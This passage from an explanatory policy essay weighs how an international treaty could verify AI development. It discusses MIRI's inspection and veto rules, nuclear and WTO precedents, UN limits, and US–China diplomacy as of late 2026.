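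Smaller states could object that the strongest countries would exempt themselves. Under MIRI's treaty, neither the United States nor China would have to accept a challenge inspection that it opposed, but C would have to accept one that both of them wanted. MIRI replies that no agreement can work without these two countries and that they won't join one that goes against their interests. Each would also keep watching the other with its own intelligence services. That may be enough for the two powers, but D would have no comparable way to check either.

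Leaving rivals out would cause different problems. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that verification requires visibility where the risks are, not just where governments already trust one another, and that states are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. A group of friendly democracies could probably agree on inspections sooner than the whole world, but it would mostly inspect data centres whose owners had little to hide from it.

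The dispute over vetoes dates from the start of nuclear arms control. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities, and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, under which it would have had to accept foreign control while the United States still had the only atomic bombs.

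A treaty can weaken a veto by requiring votes to stop an inspection instead of votes to allow it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Under MIRI's treaty, an inspection would then take place unless the United States and China both opposed it. The World Trade Organization has used a similar rule since 1995, under which a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it. The United States eventually got around the rule by blocking the appointment of appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a case. Reversing the vote would therefore help D if the council were reluctant, but not if a great power had lost interest in the treaty.

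Perhaps the biggest obstacle is that a leading state has the most to lose by joining. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, much like the American plan of 1946. This would make inspectors' work simpler, because any large project outside the monopoly would be illegal. But states would give up far more sovereignty, and the paper concludes that it is too early to say which approach is most feasible.

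MIRI replies that this technology could kill everyone, including its builders. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, China's best company would catch up in about six months, so stopping makes sense only as part of an agreement. The argument works only if leaders accept the danger, and MIRI admits that in 2025 neither government was worried enough.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, American policy experts Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster work on verification technology and more diplomacy, but also a longer American lead over China. They think a lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. But China could easily see it as a reason to hide more, and the better a country is doing in the race, the less it gains from stopping.

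### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United Nations is active on AI but has limited authority over it. Its scientific panel published a first global assessment in July 2026, but the General Assembly confined both the panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) argues that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work and that no arrangement exists for evaluating training runs. British and American government institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina wants the UN to provide similar assurance to the other 191 member states. That would be useful for models that companies are willing to submit, but a covert project would not submit its model.

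The United States has opposed giving international bodies more power over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by such bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In November 2026 the United States opposed binding rules even on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times describes Washington as cautious about restraints that might slow American technology during its rivalry with China. China has been more willing to treat AI as an arms control issue and has proposed a world AI organisation, but it has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

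The United States and China have made more progress with each other. Before President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, Bessent said the two governments had discussed warning each other about dangerous AI incidents (TechSpot, *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, 2026). After the meeting, the governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but it is uncertain whether the dialogue has formally met.

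Pressure for a stronger agreement is growing inside the industry. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the call, which might make inspections easier to negotiate, since the companies own many of the secrets inspectors would see.

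Nuclear diplomacy offers a small sign that the United States and China might one day open sensitive sites to each other. Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow* reports that American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, possibly including American national laboratories. Chinese participants first raised the idea, although China has long resisted arms control talks on American terms. They have not agreed on any visits, and the discussions don't cover data centres.

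None of these processes gives anyone the power to inspect an AI project in another country. D could describe the project in C to the UN panel, or ask the United States and China to discuss it, but C could still refuse to let inspectors into the data centre.
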